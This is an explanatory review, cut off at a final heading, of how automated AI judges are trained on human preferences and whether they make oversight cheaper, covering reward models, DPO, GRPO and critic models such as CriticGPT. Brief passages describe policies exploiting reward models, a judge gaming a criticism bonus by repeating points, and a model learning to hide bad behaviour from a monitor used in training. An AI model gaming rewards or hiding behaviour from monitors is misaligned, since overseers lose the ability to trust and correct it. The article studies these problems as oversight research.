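# Training automated judges on human feedback, and whether they make AI oversight cheaper

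## What is an automated judge, and what is it supposed to save?

An automated judge is an AI model that scores, ranks or criticises another AI model's output so that people don't have to check all of it. Most judges are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT, and they mostly assess text: answers to questions, summaries, computer code and logs of software agents' work. Developers use them to save time and money. In *When AIs Judge AIs*, Yu (2025) calls human evaluation the gold standard for qualities such as usefulness or coherence, but also costly, slow and hard to scale. When an agent takes many steps, Yu considers it impractical for a person to assess each one.

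People also miss mistakes. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that evaluators are often paid a fixed amount per example, which rewards haste. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, and another from the same year, by Perry and colleagues, in which people overlooked security holes that coding assistants had introduced. Models have improved a great deal since then, but that does not obviously make their mistakes easier to catch. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, expect supervision to get harder as a system becomes more capable than its overseer, especially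 at machine scale and speed. They do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems.

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) define it as the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. A judge trained on human labels can plainly help with the shortage of human time in the first definition, since it repeats the labellers' verdicts at a lower price. It is much less clear whether it helps with the shortage of human competence in the second, because labels from people who could not see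 a security hole contain no information about it.

Bowman and colleagues tried to study the harder case with 2022 models. Their design, known as sandwiching, uses tasks on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, and tests whether ordinary people can get reliable work from the model without expert help. Ten hired participants, five for each of two sets of multiple-choice questions, worked through 100 questions per set with an error-prone chat assistant. With its help, they beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. These figures leave out one participant in each group whose unaided scores were far higher than the others', so they cover only four people per task. The experiment did not save labour, because a person still worked on every question.

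Four years on, the problem remains open. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists more reliable oversight among its research frontiers, but warns that the same techniques could help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls it premature to rank the candidate methods for agents in production, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. That last remark applies to elaborate protocols such as debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a human judge, but not to the reward model, the simplest automated judge, which developers have used to train commercial chatbots for years.

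### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A reward model is a judge that returns a single number. It is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper and colleagues divide into three steps. First, people give feedback on a model's outputs, typically by choosing the better of two. Second, a reward model learns to imitate that feedback. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model, which researchers call the policy, so that its outputs earn higher rewards. By 2023, according to Casper and colleagues, developers had used RLHF to train GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat.

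Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave RLHF its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, working with Atari games and simulated robots instead of language. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and, for each pair, picked the better clip, declared a tie or skipped the pair. A neural network learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of behaviour, on the assumption that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total. The policy trained against the predicted reward while contractors compared new clips.

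Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so the 700 comparisons they made on the robot tasks took between 35 and 58 minutes. Across all the experiments with real people, the human time ranged from half an hour to five hours, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this made human oversight cheap enough for practical use with the best reinforcement learning systems of the day.

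That claim covers human time but not computing, and it comes from tasks most of which had a true score to check the result against. Christiano and colleagues also found that collecting comparisons throughout training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. People therefore need to keep labelling during training, because as the policy changes, it produces behaviour that the earlier comparisons did not cover.

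For language models, pairs of replies replace the clips, and the rest of the method stays the same. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the steps slightly differently, starting with instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests. Lambert also describes RLHF as now just one part of the final stage of training a language model. A newer part rewards the policy for answers that a program can verify. A learned judge is unnecessary when such a program can check everything that matters. The argument for using one depends on what the program can't check, including tone, clarity, judgement and faults that no test covers.

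### Where a judge can stand

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) name three settings where language-model judges have become an alternative to human raters: RLHF pipelines, benchmarking, and evaluation inside applications. The same piece of code can be judged in all three. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up a customer's orders by name. The assistant returns code that runs and reads well but pastes the name straight into the database query, so a stranger could type a command in place of a name and read the whole table.

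During training, the judge supplies the reward. The assistant writes several versions of the function, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes versions like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge gives high marks to tidy code and overlooks the hole, the assistant will write more tidy code with holes. The judge also has to be cheap enough to run on every version.

Before release, the developer tests the finished assistant on a fixed set of requests, including this one, and a judge scores the answers. The developer uses the scores to make decisions, such as whether the new version is better than the old one. If the judge misses a fault at this stage, the assistant stays the same, but the developer overestimates how good it is. Judges used for this purpose can be elaborate. Yu describes one, itself an agent, that follows a coding agent through 55 development tasks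 and checks along the way whether the code compiles and which of the user's requirements it meets.

Once deployed, a judge reads each answer before it reaches the programmer and accepts it, blocks it or passes it to a person. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies a strict version for database queries, in which the system accepts a generated query only if every language model in a committee approves it. The study checks the committee's verdicts by running the queries. When a judge misses an error, the error ends up in somebody's software. A false alarm means that a person has to review a good answer or the programmer has to do without it.

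Shah and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about using one judge everywhere. They want monitoring to continue through training and deployment, but they note that a developer may not want to use the monitor as a training signal, because the AI system could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. By that argument, at least one judge has to stay out of the training loop, so a developer who wants judges for both training and monitoring has to pay for more than one.

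### Three meanings of a judge tuned with RLHF

Proposals to tune judges with RLHF can mean three different things, and the human work differs in each.

Training a judge on human feedback usually means fitting a reward model to human comparisons. In the coding example, people mark which of two versions of the function they prefer, and the judge learns to give the preferred version a higher score. This is only the middle step of RLHF, and it uses supervised learning. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the policy trains against the finished judge.

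Reinforcement learning can also train the judge itself. A generative judge writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, and the training algorithm rewards it when the verdict matches the human label. People still supply only the verdicts, so a judge can earn its reward for preferring the safer function even if it gives a bad reason.

In the remaining case, people rate the output of a critic, a model that writes down the faults it finds, such as a query that accepts raw user input. The critic is trained to produce critiques that people rate highly. Bowman and colleagues describe a loop of this kind, in which people use a critique assistant to help them supervise both a model and the assistant itself. The hope is that people can confirm a fault once the critic points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves.

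Many published judges fit none of these descriptions. Yu's basic case is a strong general model that is given a prompt listing the criteria and has not been tuned on human feedback for judging. Any saving that a study reports for such a judge comes from prompting, so it is little evidence of how much further human labels would help.

### The proposal for many specialised judges

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for replacing one general judge with many narrow ones. Six of the ten researchers who wrote this position paper are affiliated with the company Martian. Their framework, called expert orchestration, has two parts. Judges assess models, each on a single quality such as factual accuracy, legality, adherence to ethical principles or the presence of invented facts. Routers then use those assessments, the user's preferences and each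 model's price to send a query to the model best suited to it. For example, a router would send a legal question to a legal model and would avoid using an expensive frontier system for a sum.

They argue that no single model can be the best at everything, and that fixing a general model in one area tends to make it worse in another. They consider a specialist model easier to maintain because its field has clearer measures of success and fewer situations to test, human experts can concentrate on it, and fixing it doesn't affect the other models. For the judges, they also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on majority votes. If jurors decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more reliable as the jury grows.

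That argument depends mainly on the judges being independent. Quirke and colleagues concede that many specialised models will be derived from the same foundation models, which they regard as a strength because it makes fuller use of those foundation models. But judges derived from the same model may well share blind spots, and the theorem does not cover mistakes that all the judges make together. The paper also leaves open how to build the judges. It treats fine-tuned models, rule-based systems and human evaluation as topics for research, and RLHF mainly as one of the laborious ways of patching a general model.

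In a follow-up at a 48-hour hackathon run by Apart Research and Martian, José Faustino and three teammates trained a small model to combine the scores of ten judges into one. Each judge was a language model with a written rubric for a quality such as conciseness or factuality. The team compared the combined score with a target score for each of 10,000 prompt-answer pairs. The targets were meant to represent human preferences, but a large language model produced them while playing eight invented personas. The best combination accounted for 57% of the variation in the target scores, against 24% for a plain average of the ten judges. The paper version, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025), also uses prompted judges and simulated raters. The result shows that a learned combination can beat an average at predicting simulated human preferences, but it doesn't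 test the value of real human labels.

The full design takes preference training from the RLHF literature, the division of labour among judges from expert orchestration, and critique from research on scalable oversight. Nobody in this line of work proposes all three together.

### The four parts of oversight cost

The cost of overseeing a model has four parts. People have to label examples. Somebody has to train the judge on those labels, and train it again when the models or the standards change. The judge then has to run, once or several times, on every output it covers. Finally, some faulty outputs get past it and do harm. For *N* outputs the sum looks like this:

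oversight cost = labelling + judge training + *N* × *c* + *N* × *e* × *m* × *h*

Here *c* is the price of one verdict, *e* the share of outputs with a serious fault, *m* the share of those faults that the judge misses, and *h* the average harm from one missed fault. The time people spend on cases the judge refers to them counts as labelling.

The cost of missed flaws can outweigh the other costs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a coding assistant gives a million answers a month, and 2% of them have a serious flaw. A judge that misses 30% of the flaws lets 6,000 through, while a cheaper judge that misses 40% lets 8,000 through. If the cheaper judge saves one cent per answer, it saves $10,000 a month but misses 2,000 more flaws, so it saves money overall only if a missed flaw costs less than $5 on average. A typo in a comment may cost less than that, but a leaked customer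 table costs more.

Cutting one part of the cost can also raise another. Casper and colleagues describe a tension between cost and quality in human feedback, and expect tight budgets to push companies towards free data from product users, which can be biased or even poisoned. Saving money on labels may then lead to missed errors. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* describes a similar tradeoff in running costs. Conventional reward models are fast but easy to exploit and weak on unfamiliar inputs, whereas strong judges that reason handle such inputs better but cost significantly more to run. Faustino's post lists several expenses of the ten-judge system without giving prices, including human annotation, running every example through every judge, and retraining whenever the set of judges changes. Running 10,000 examples through ten judges requires 100,000 verdicts before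 the system has overseen anything.

Searches up to October 2026 found no publication that states one overall saving for judges that combine human-feedback training, a mixture of specialists and self-critique. The figure most easily mistaken for one measures savings on answering users' queries. It comes from Quirke and colleagues' paper, which credits FrugalGPT, a 2023 system, with cutting costs by a factor of up to 2.4 at similar quality. FrugalGPT tries one model after another and stops at the first answer whose score from a judge clears a threshold. The judge adds to the cost, but it saves money by reducing calls to the more expensive answering models.

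## How is a judge trained on human preferences?

A judge is usually trained on records of which of two answers a person preferred. In the coding example, the labeller prefers answer A, which handles the customer's name safely, to answer B, which would let a stranger run commands on the database. Developers collect choices like this because people often find comparing two answers much easier than writing an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*.

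### Scores from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers often take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and replace it with one that outputs a single number. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to the human choices. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

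Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. The sigmoid function turns any difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice.

Suppose the model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so if the labeller preferred A, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller preferred B, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to 1 − P, so the surprising label has almost three times as much effect as the expected one. This helps when the model is wrong, but it also gives a large effect to a mistaken label, such as when a labeller overlooks the security hole and picks B for its tidier code.

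The formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the label exactly as well as 2.0 and 1.0, and because people compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the fit. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore advise fixing the scale by convention or reading the scores only as rankings. A judge that has to accept or block a single answer after deployment needs a pass mark, which someone has to set using other data because the comparisons don't supply one.

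The size of a score difference is also ambiguous. If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer answer B to answer A, the loss is lowest when B scores about 1.0 higher. This is true whether everyone sees B as slightly better, or 73 labellers like its style and only 27 notice a serious fault in it. In the second case, the model learns to prefer the faulty answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that a preference label doesn't show which quality decided the choice, so the model has to infer it from patterns across the dataset. If the preferred answers are often detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness even where they are irrelevant. A policy trained to maximise the model's score can exploit this tendency, which is one way overoptimisation happens.

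Reward models that return only a number remain competitive with generative judges, which write out a judgement. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on seven test sets, the 8-billion-parameter reward model Skywork-Reward averaged 68.7%, while their own 7-billion-parameter generative judge reached about 63%. Among larger models, their 32-billion-parameter generative judge averaged 73.0%, against 71.8% for a number-only model with 70 billion parameters. The systems had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out a judgement, but it gives a developer who can only run a small judge little reason to assume that a generative one will be more accurate.

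### Judges that write their verdicts

A generative judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The most direct way to train one is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model finished judgements and train it to reproduce them word by word. This teaches the format and the criteria, but someone has to write the judgements, because a human label supplies only the verdict.

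Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares two judgements of the same case, one preferred and one rejected. Developers can make such pairs from ordinary human labels by sampling several judgements from the model and pairing one that ends in the person's choice with one that doesn't. DPO then reuses the Bradley-Terry loss, but without a separate reward model. The score of a judgement is

score = β × log(probability under the judge in training / probability under a frozen copy)

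where the frozen copy preserves the judge as it was before this stage and β sets how strongly training holds the judge near that copy. Take β = 0.1. If training has made the preferred judgement about 148 times as probable as it was and the rejected one 148 times less probable, their scores are +0.5 and −0.5. The difference is 1.0, and the loss is again 0.31.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained judges on 16,000 examples using supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. For the DPO stage, they altered features of a case that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order, length or formatting of the answers, and trained the judge to prefer judgements that followed the stated criteria over ones that showed a bias. In the reinforcement learning stage, they rewarded the judge when its scores for individual answers were compatible with its pairwise comparisons,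 rather than when it matched a human label.

The 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human annotators on 76.8% of a test set called PandaLM, up from 69.6% for the model it was trained from. Without the DPO stage, agreement was 75.7%, and without supervised fine-tuning it was 74.1%, so DPO contributed about one point on this test. The ablation didn't measure how often a verdict flipped when the answers were swapped, so it doesn't establish how much of the order effect DPO removed. The last stage was meant to make the judge's one-at-a-time scores more consistent with its comparisons. Consistency rose from 60.6% to 65.5%, so the two still conflicted in about a third of cases.

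### Rewarding the right verdict

In outcome-supervised reinforcement learning, the judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't, so it needs no example judgements to copy. This had become the dominant way to train generative judges by 2026, according to Wang and colleagues and to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

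Many of these projects use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. For each pair of answers, the judge writes several judgements, and the algorithm compares their rewards with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose the judge assesses the two database functions eight times and picks the safe one six times. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right judgement gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.43, or about −1.73. Training then makes the six right judgements more probable and the two wrong ones less probable, but limits how far one update can change the judge. The rarer outcome always gets the larger weight, so if only two of the eight judgements had been right, each of those would have had an advantage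 of +1.73 and each of the other six −0.58.

When all eight judgements are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the developer has paid for a label and eight judgements that provide no training signal. Labels are therefore most useful on cases that the judge gets right some of the time, and these cases change as the judge improves.

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict does raise accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter open model this way on 164,062 preference pairs, and its average accuracy on the seven test sets rose from 52.1% to 61.6%. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried the same kind of reward on a different model of the same size, in a project with 20,000 training examples. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.5% on questions with checkable answers, but only from 60.4% to 62.7% on a test of human preferences.

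### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verdict has only two possible values, so a judge that guesses is right half the time. Suppose, for example, that a judge reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts, always reaching the right verdict when it does, and guesses in the other 60%. It is right 70% of the time, but guesses account for 30 of those 70 percentage points. About 43% of the rewarded judgements therefore contain no sound reasoning, and GRPO reinforces their entire text. The problem is much smaller in mathematics, where a model rarely reaches the correct number by accident.

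Wang and colleagues measured how often judges reach the right verdict with flawed criticism, using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators explained their preferences in writing. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether each judge's criticisms matched the annotator's. Among right verdicts, the criticism was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. These models date from 2025 or are built on models from that year. The test is strict, because a judge could fail despite giving a good reason that the annotator hadn't mentioned. But some of the examples are plain errors, such as a judge that called two accounts of the French Revolution factually correct when the annotator had found inaccuracies in one.

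In the coding case, a judge that prefers answer A for its extra comments will misjudge an unsafe function that has plenty of comments. The reward also gives no direct guidance on which criteria to use. Hong and colleagues distinguish between choosing the criteria for a case and applying them carefully. For a sum, correctness is the obvious criterion and the difficulty is in checking it. For a chat reply, two careful judges can disagree because one gives more weight to brevity and the other to warmth. Yet GRPO gives the word that names the criterion the same credit as every other word in the judgement.

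Training can similarly leave a judge with position bias, meaning that its verdict changes when the two answers swap places. A judge that favours the first answer earns a full reward whenever the better answer comes first, and the algorithm never compares its verdicts on the two orders. Hong and colleagues swapped the order between passes through the training data, which stops the judge from gaining by always favouring one position but doesn't directly reward consistent verdicts. A developer can enforce consistency when using the judge by running it on both orders and accepting only matching verdicts, which doubles the running cost.

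### Learning from written reasons

HelpSteer3 includes written explanations, so a judge can be rewarded for its reasoning as well as its verdict. Wang and colleagues gave the judge 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 for a right one, plus a bonus if the verdict was right and the main points of the judge's criticism matched the human's closely enough. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, compared the points.

The human text made this check much more reliable. On 49 judgements that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini correctly identified sound and flawed criticism 86% of the time when it could compare the main points with the annotator's, and 49% of the time without the human text. The sample is small, but the difference is 18 of the 49 judgements.

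Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human criticism. For the others, the researchers trained a second reward model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the judge's writing changed. In a separate test, they withheld the human criticism for half of HelpSteer3, and this method worked about as well as using criticism for all of it. Leaving out the bonus where human criticism was missing worked worse than using verdicts alone, which the researchers attribute to conflicting rewards.

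The improvement over verdict-only training was modest. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter judge, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. Verdict-only training reached 61.6%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than the 3.2 implied by the printed average. Ordinary preference labels had already added 9.4 points. The new judge also beat two published judges built on the same base model, RM-R1 at 57.6% and RRM at 58.9%, but those were trained on different data, so the verdict-only version is the fairer baseline.

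This method also makes training slower and more expensive. Each step took 196 seconds instead of 156, even with much of the extra work running in parallel. For the 1,200 steps on 32 graphics processors that Wang and colleagues describe, that is about 65 hours instead of 52, and the fees for GPT-5 mini are extra. The judge also learned to exploit the bonus. When the researchers measured only how many of the human's points it covered, it produced too many criticisms. After they began to penalise irrelevant points too, it learned in long runs to repeat the same criticism, so they had to instruct the matching model to check for repetition.

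Hong and colleagues instead use the written reason for self-distillation, in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student is given the prompt and the two answers, and writes a judgement. The teacher is also given the annotator's one- or two-sentence reason, and calculates the probability of every possible next word at each position in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the annotator objected that answer B was open to attack, the teacher might give "security" a higher probability at the point where the student is listing its criteria. Because the student is never given the reason, it can learn to bring up security without one.

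In a sample of 102 judgements, the passages that named and defined criteria made up 17% of the text but accounted for 44% of the difference between teacher and student. The written reason therefore had much of its effect on these passages, where a reward based only on the verdict gives the least guidance.

Hong and colleagues found that the method worked better when they ignored most of the teacher's corrections. They measured how much the written reason reduced the model's uncertainty at each position, and trained only on the 30% of positions where the reduction was smallest. Their interpretation is that a very confident teacher encourages the student to memorise a particular phrase, while a less certain one leaves several suitable criteria open. The choice of positions did affect the results. With the larger of their two models, the chosen 30% gave an average of 82.5%, compared with 79.6%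 for positions kept at random and 79.2% for those at the opposite end of the range.

Both judges were open Qwen models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, trained on a cleaned version of HelpSteer3. The baseline was Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with a reward based only on the verdict. Averaged over the RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 benchmarks, the smaller judge scored 79.0% against the baseline's 76.1%, and the larger one scored 82.5% against 80.3%. The larger judge scored 80.2% when using all positions, no better than the baseline.

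These averages combine gains and losses. The larger judge gained 6.5 points on chat and 7.4 on factuality, but on RewardBench 2 it lost 3.3 points on mathematics and 4.0 on safety. A developer who mainly wants to catch dangerous answers might reasonably choose the verdict-only version. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from 2025 that the researchers only prompted, averaged 84.5%, so in this comparison the reason to prefer the trained judge would have to be its running cost or control over the model.

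The two groups disagree about how costly written reasons are to collect. Wang and colleagues call human criticism costly and hard to collect at high quality. Hong and colleagues consider a short reason the easiest kind of text to obtain, because an annotator has to work out why one answer is better before choosing it. Both could be right, since naming the deciding factor in a sentence takes less work than writing a thorough critique. Neither group compares the cost of a written reason with that of an extra preference label.

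### Judges that can solve the problem but misjudge the answer

A judge may also fail to use knowledge it already has. Sun and colleagues gave models problems to solve, then asked them to compare two answers to each problem. The models judged wrongly on 15% to 35% of the problems they had solved correctly, depending on the model. In one example, a model answered 10 to a question about the graph of a function, then preferred a response that gave 4 and criticised the one that gave 10.

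In the researchers' method, Solve-to-Judge (S2J), the judge writes its own solution before it assesses the two answers. The judge earns a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution and another 0.5 for a correct verdict. A program checks the solution when the problem has a known answer. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, a separate reward model scores the judge's own answer and the two candidates, and the judge gets the solving reward if its answer scores closer to the better candidate than to the worse one. If the reward model ranks the two candidates in the wrong order, the researchers ignore its scores and base the reward on the verdict alone.

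On three sets of checkable questions, the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, misjudged 37.3% of the problems it could solve. Verdict-only training reduced this to 30.4%, and S2J reduced it to 21.1%. Rewarding only the solution raised it to 44.5%, so practice at solving problems doesn't by itself make a model a better judge.

Across four judging benchmarks, S2J raised average accuracy from 66.9% to 72.7% using 20,000 training examples. RM-R1 reached 71.3% with 72,700 preference pairs, and RRM reached 68.4% with 112,000. These totals aren't a direct comparison of human labeling, because many of S2J's examples had answers that a program could check and so didn't need a human preference. Sun and colleagues describe the process as self-evolving, without distillation from a more powerful model. It still depends on the separate reward model, which was trained on its own preference data, and a larger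 Qwen model generated some of the answers in the training pairs. On the one benchmark of human preferences, S2J scored 64.3%, slightly below RM-R1's 65.2%.

### Whose preferences are in the data?

"Preference data" covers labels from several sources, only some of them human. Wang and colleagues' training set is a typical mixture. HelpSteer3 makes up 22% of it, and another 19% comes from Magpie, a collection of prompts and answers written by language models. A judge trained on such a mixture learns partly from people, partly from programs that check answers, and partly from other models. The sets used to test judges are just as varied.

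| Data | Where the preference comes from | Use |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Human annotators, who also wrote reasons | Training by Wang and colleagues, Hong and colleagues and Sun and colleagues |
| LitBench | Readers' upvotes | Training and testing by Wang and colleagues |
| PandaLM test set | Human annotators | Testing by Yang and colleagues |
| WebInstruct pairs | A program that checks model-written answers | Training by Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues |
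| FairJudge's DPO pairs | A stronger model | Training by Yang and colleagues |
| RMB | GPT-4o | Testing by Sun and colleagues |
| RM-Bench | Checkable answers and deliberate errors | Testing by Hong and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 | A mixture of model judges, checkable answers and people | Testing by Wang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues |

Labels from a program or a model take less human time, and for mathematics they may well be more accurate, but they don't seem to fully replace human labels for predicting what people prefer. When Sun and colleagues trained only on mathematics, their judge's accuracy on human preferences fell from 60.4% to 54.7%, below that of the untrained model. Adding the knowledge questions from WebInstruct brought it back to 59.8%, and adding human labels from HelpSteer3 brought it to 64.3%. The human labels also raised accuracy on checkable questions from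 63.1% to 65.5%.

Hong and colleagues compared human and model-written feedback more directly. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write detailed criteria for every training example, on average 7.7 times as long as the human reason, and trained the smaller judge on these instead. The judge averaged 77.7% with the model's criteria and 79.0% with the human reasons. Nearly all of the difference came from RewardBench 2, while the scores on RM-Bench were almost equal. The researchers suggest that the short human reasons mostly cover what decided the choice, whereas the longer criteria include less relevant points. This is a single comparison at one model size, and both versions used human preference labels.

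The human data also has faults. After removing ties and multilingual examples from HelpSteer3, Hong and colleagues found that about 35% of the remaining rows were exact duplicates. Of the roughly 1,553 distinct examples in the validation set, about 918 also appeared in the training set. The number of rows overstates how many separate human judgements a developer gets. A judge trained on the uncleaned data can also score well on the validation set by remembering the answers, which makes HelpSteer3 results weaker evidence than results on other human-labelled tests. On two of those tests, HREF and SCAN-HPD, which use majority votes of human raters, Wang and colleagues' written-feedback method beat verdict-only training by 2.8 and 1.1 points respectively.

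## What do critique and self-critique add?

People wrote the reasons in HelpSteer3, but a model can also write critiques. These may help reviewers, because checking a criticism is often easier than finding the fault. In the coding example, a reviewer could read the function several times without noticing the security hole, but once a critic model points to the unsafe line, the reviewer only has to try an attack.

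Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compare the use of critiques to an idea from computer science, that verifying a solution can take much less work than finding one. The comparison fits true, specific criticisms, but false ones can be harder to check. If a critic falsely claims that a function fails on names with unusual characters, the reviewer may have to test many names before rejecting the claim, or may simply believe it. Saunders and colleagues warn that people may be unable to tell a misleading criticism of a good answer from a sound criticism of a bad one. Their labellers agreed about 75% of the time when comparing critiques, no more often than when comparing answers.

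A critic also doesn't help with a fault it doesn't mention. It may not detect the fault, or it may be unable to describe it.

### The first self-critiquing models

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used supervised learning to train language models to imitate human critiques. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and the same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques.

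Labellers then listed as many faults as they could in a set of summaries, alone or with eight critiques from the model. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults. To check that the critiques helped uncover real faults, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. The writers of the misleading summaries considered 71% of the assisted criticisms and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so the critiques did not noticeably increase the proportion of false criticisms.

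The critiques made oversight more thorough for about the same amount of human labour, plus the cost of the critic. Labellers took slightly longer with them because they had more faults to write down, and they still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

The researchers also tested whether the model could explain the faults it was able to detect. They chose the better of two summaries in two ways, first using the model's estimate of whether each contained a flaw, then using how serious people considered the flaws in its critiques. Using the model's estimates led to better choices, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model detects specific faults and leaves them out of its critiques. The researchers point out that it might be recognising the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor. Still, a developer who replaces a numerical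 score with written critiques may lose some ability to detect bad answers.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, another OpenAI team used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to review ChatGPT's code on realistic programming tasks (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*).

For most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as a code reviewer would. For example, a contractor might change a safe function to accept raw input. The researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but didn't strictly enforce this.

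The contractor then compared three model-written critiques of the altered code with their own description of the bug. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several features, including whether it caught the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and also gave it an overall rating. Training then followed ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation trained the critic to write critiques that scored highly.

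The inserted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for. When the code was unaltered, contractors agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests. Inserting bugs took extra human work but made the labels more reliable. It also made the training data less natural, because the bugs people insert differ from the ones language models make.

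Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems. The researchers controlled this tradeoff with a search that ran after training. For each piece of code, the critic wrote 28 candidate critiques, and the system chose the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Each quoted passage comes with a comment on a possible problem, so a larger bonus favours critiques with more comments. A developer can change the bonus without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best labels for RLHF, because testing each one would have required a separate, very expensive round of data collection.

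Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a critique. The researchers estimated, by rough extrapolation, that a ChatGPT model without this training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to miss as few bugs.

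But CriticGPT reported nonexistent problems and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its draft wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, and made fewer false or trivial claims than CriticGPT alone. Their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so the reviewers seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second labeller gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers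 the critic had flagged. People reviewed about four flagged answers for each serious problem they confirmed.

These results date from 2024 and involve short pieces of code, so they are a poor guide to how many bugs a current critic would catch in a large project. McAleese and colleagues also assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but did not train a policy on the resulting labels to test this. They note that a critic might introduce its own biases, and that consistent mistakes in the labels could make the policy worse.

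### Judges that write their own criteria

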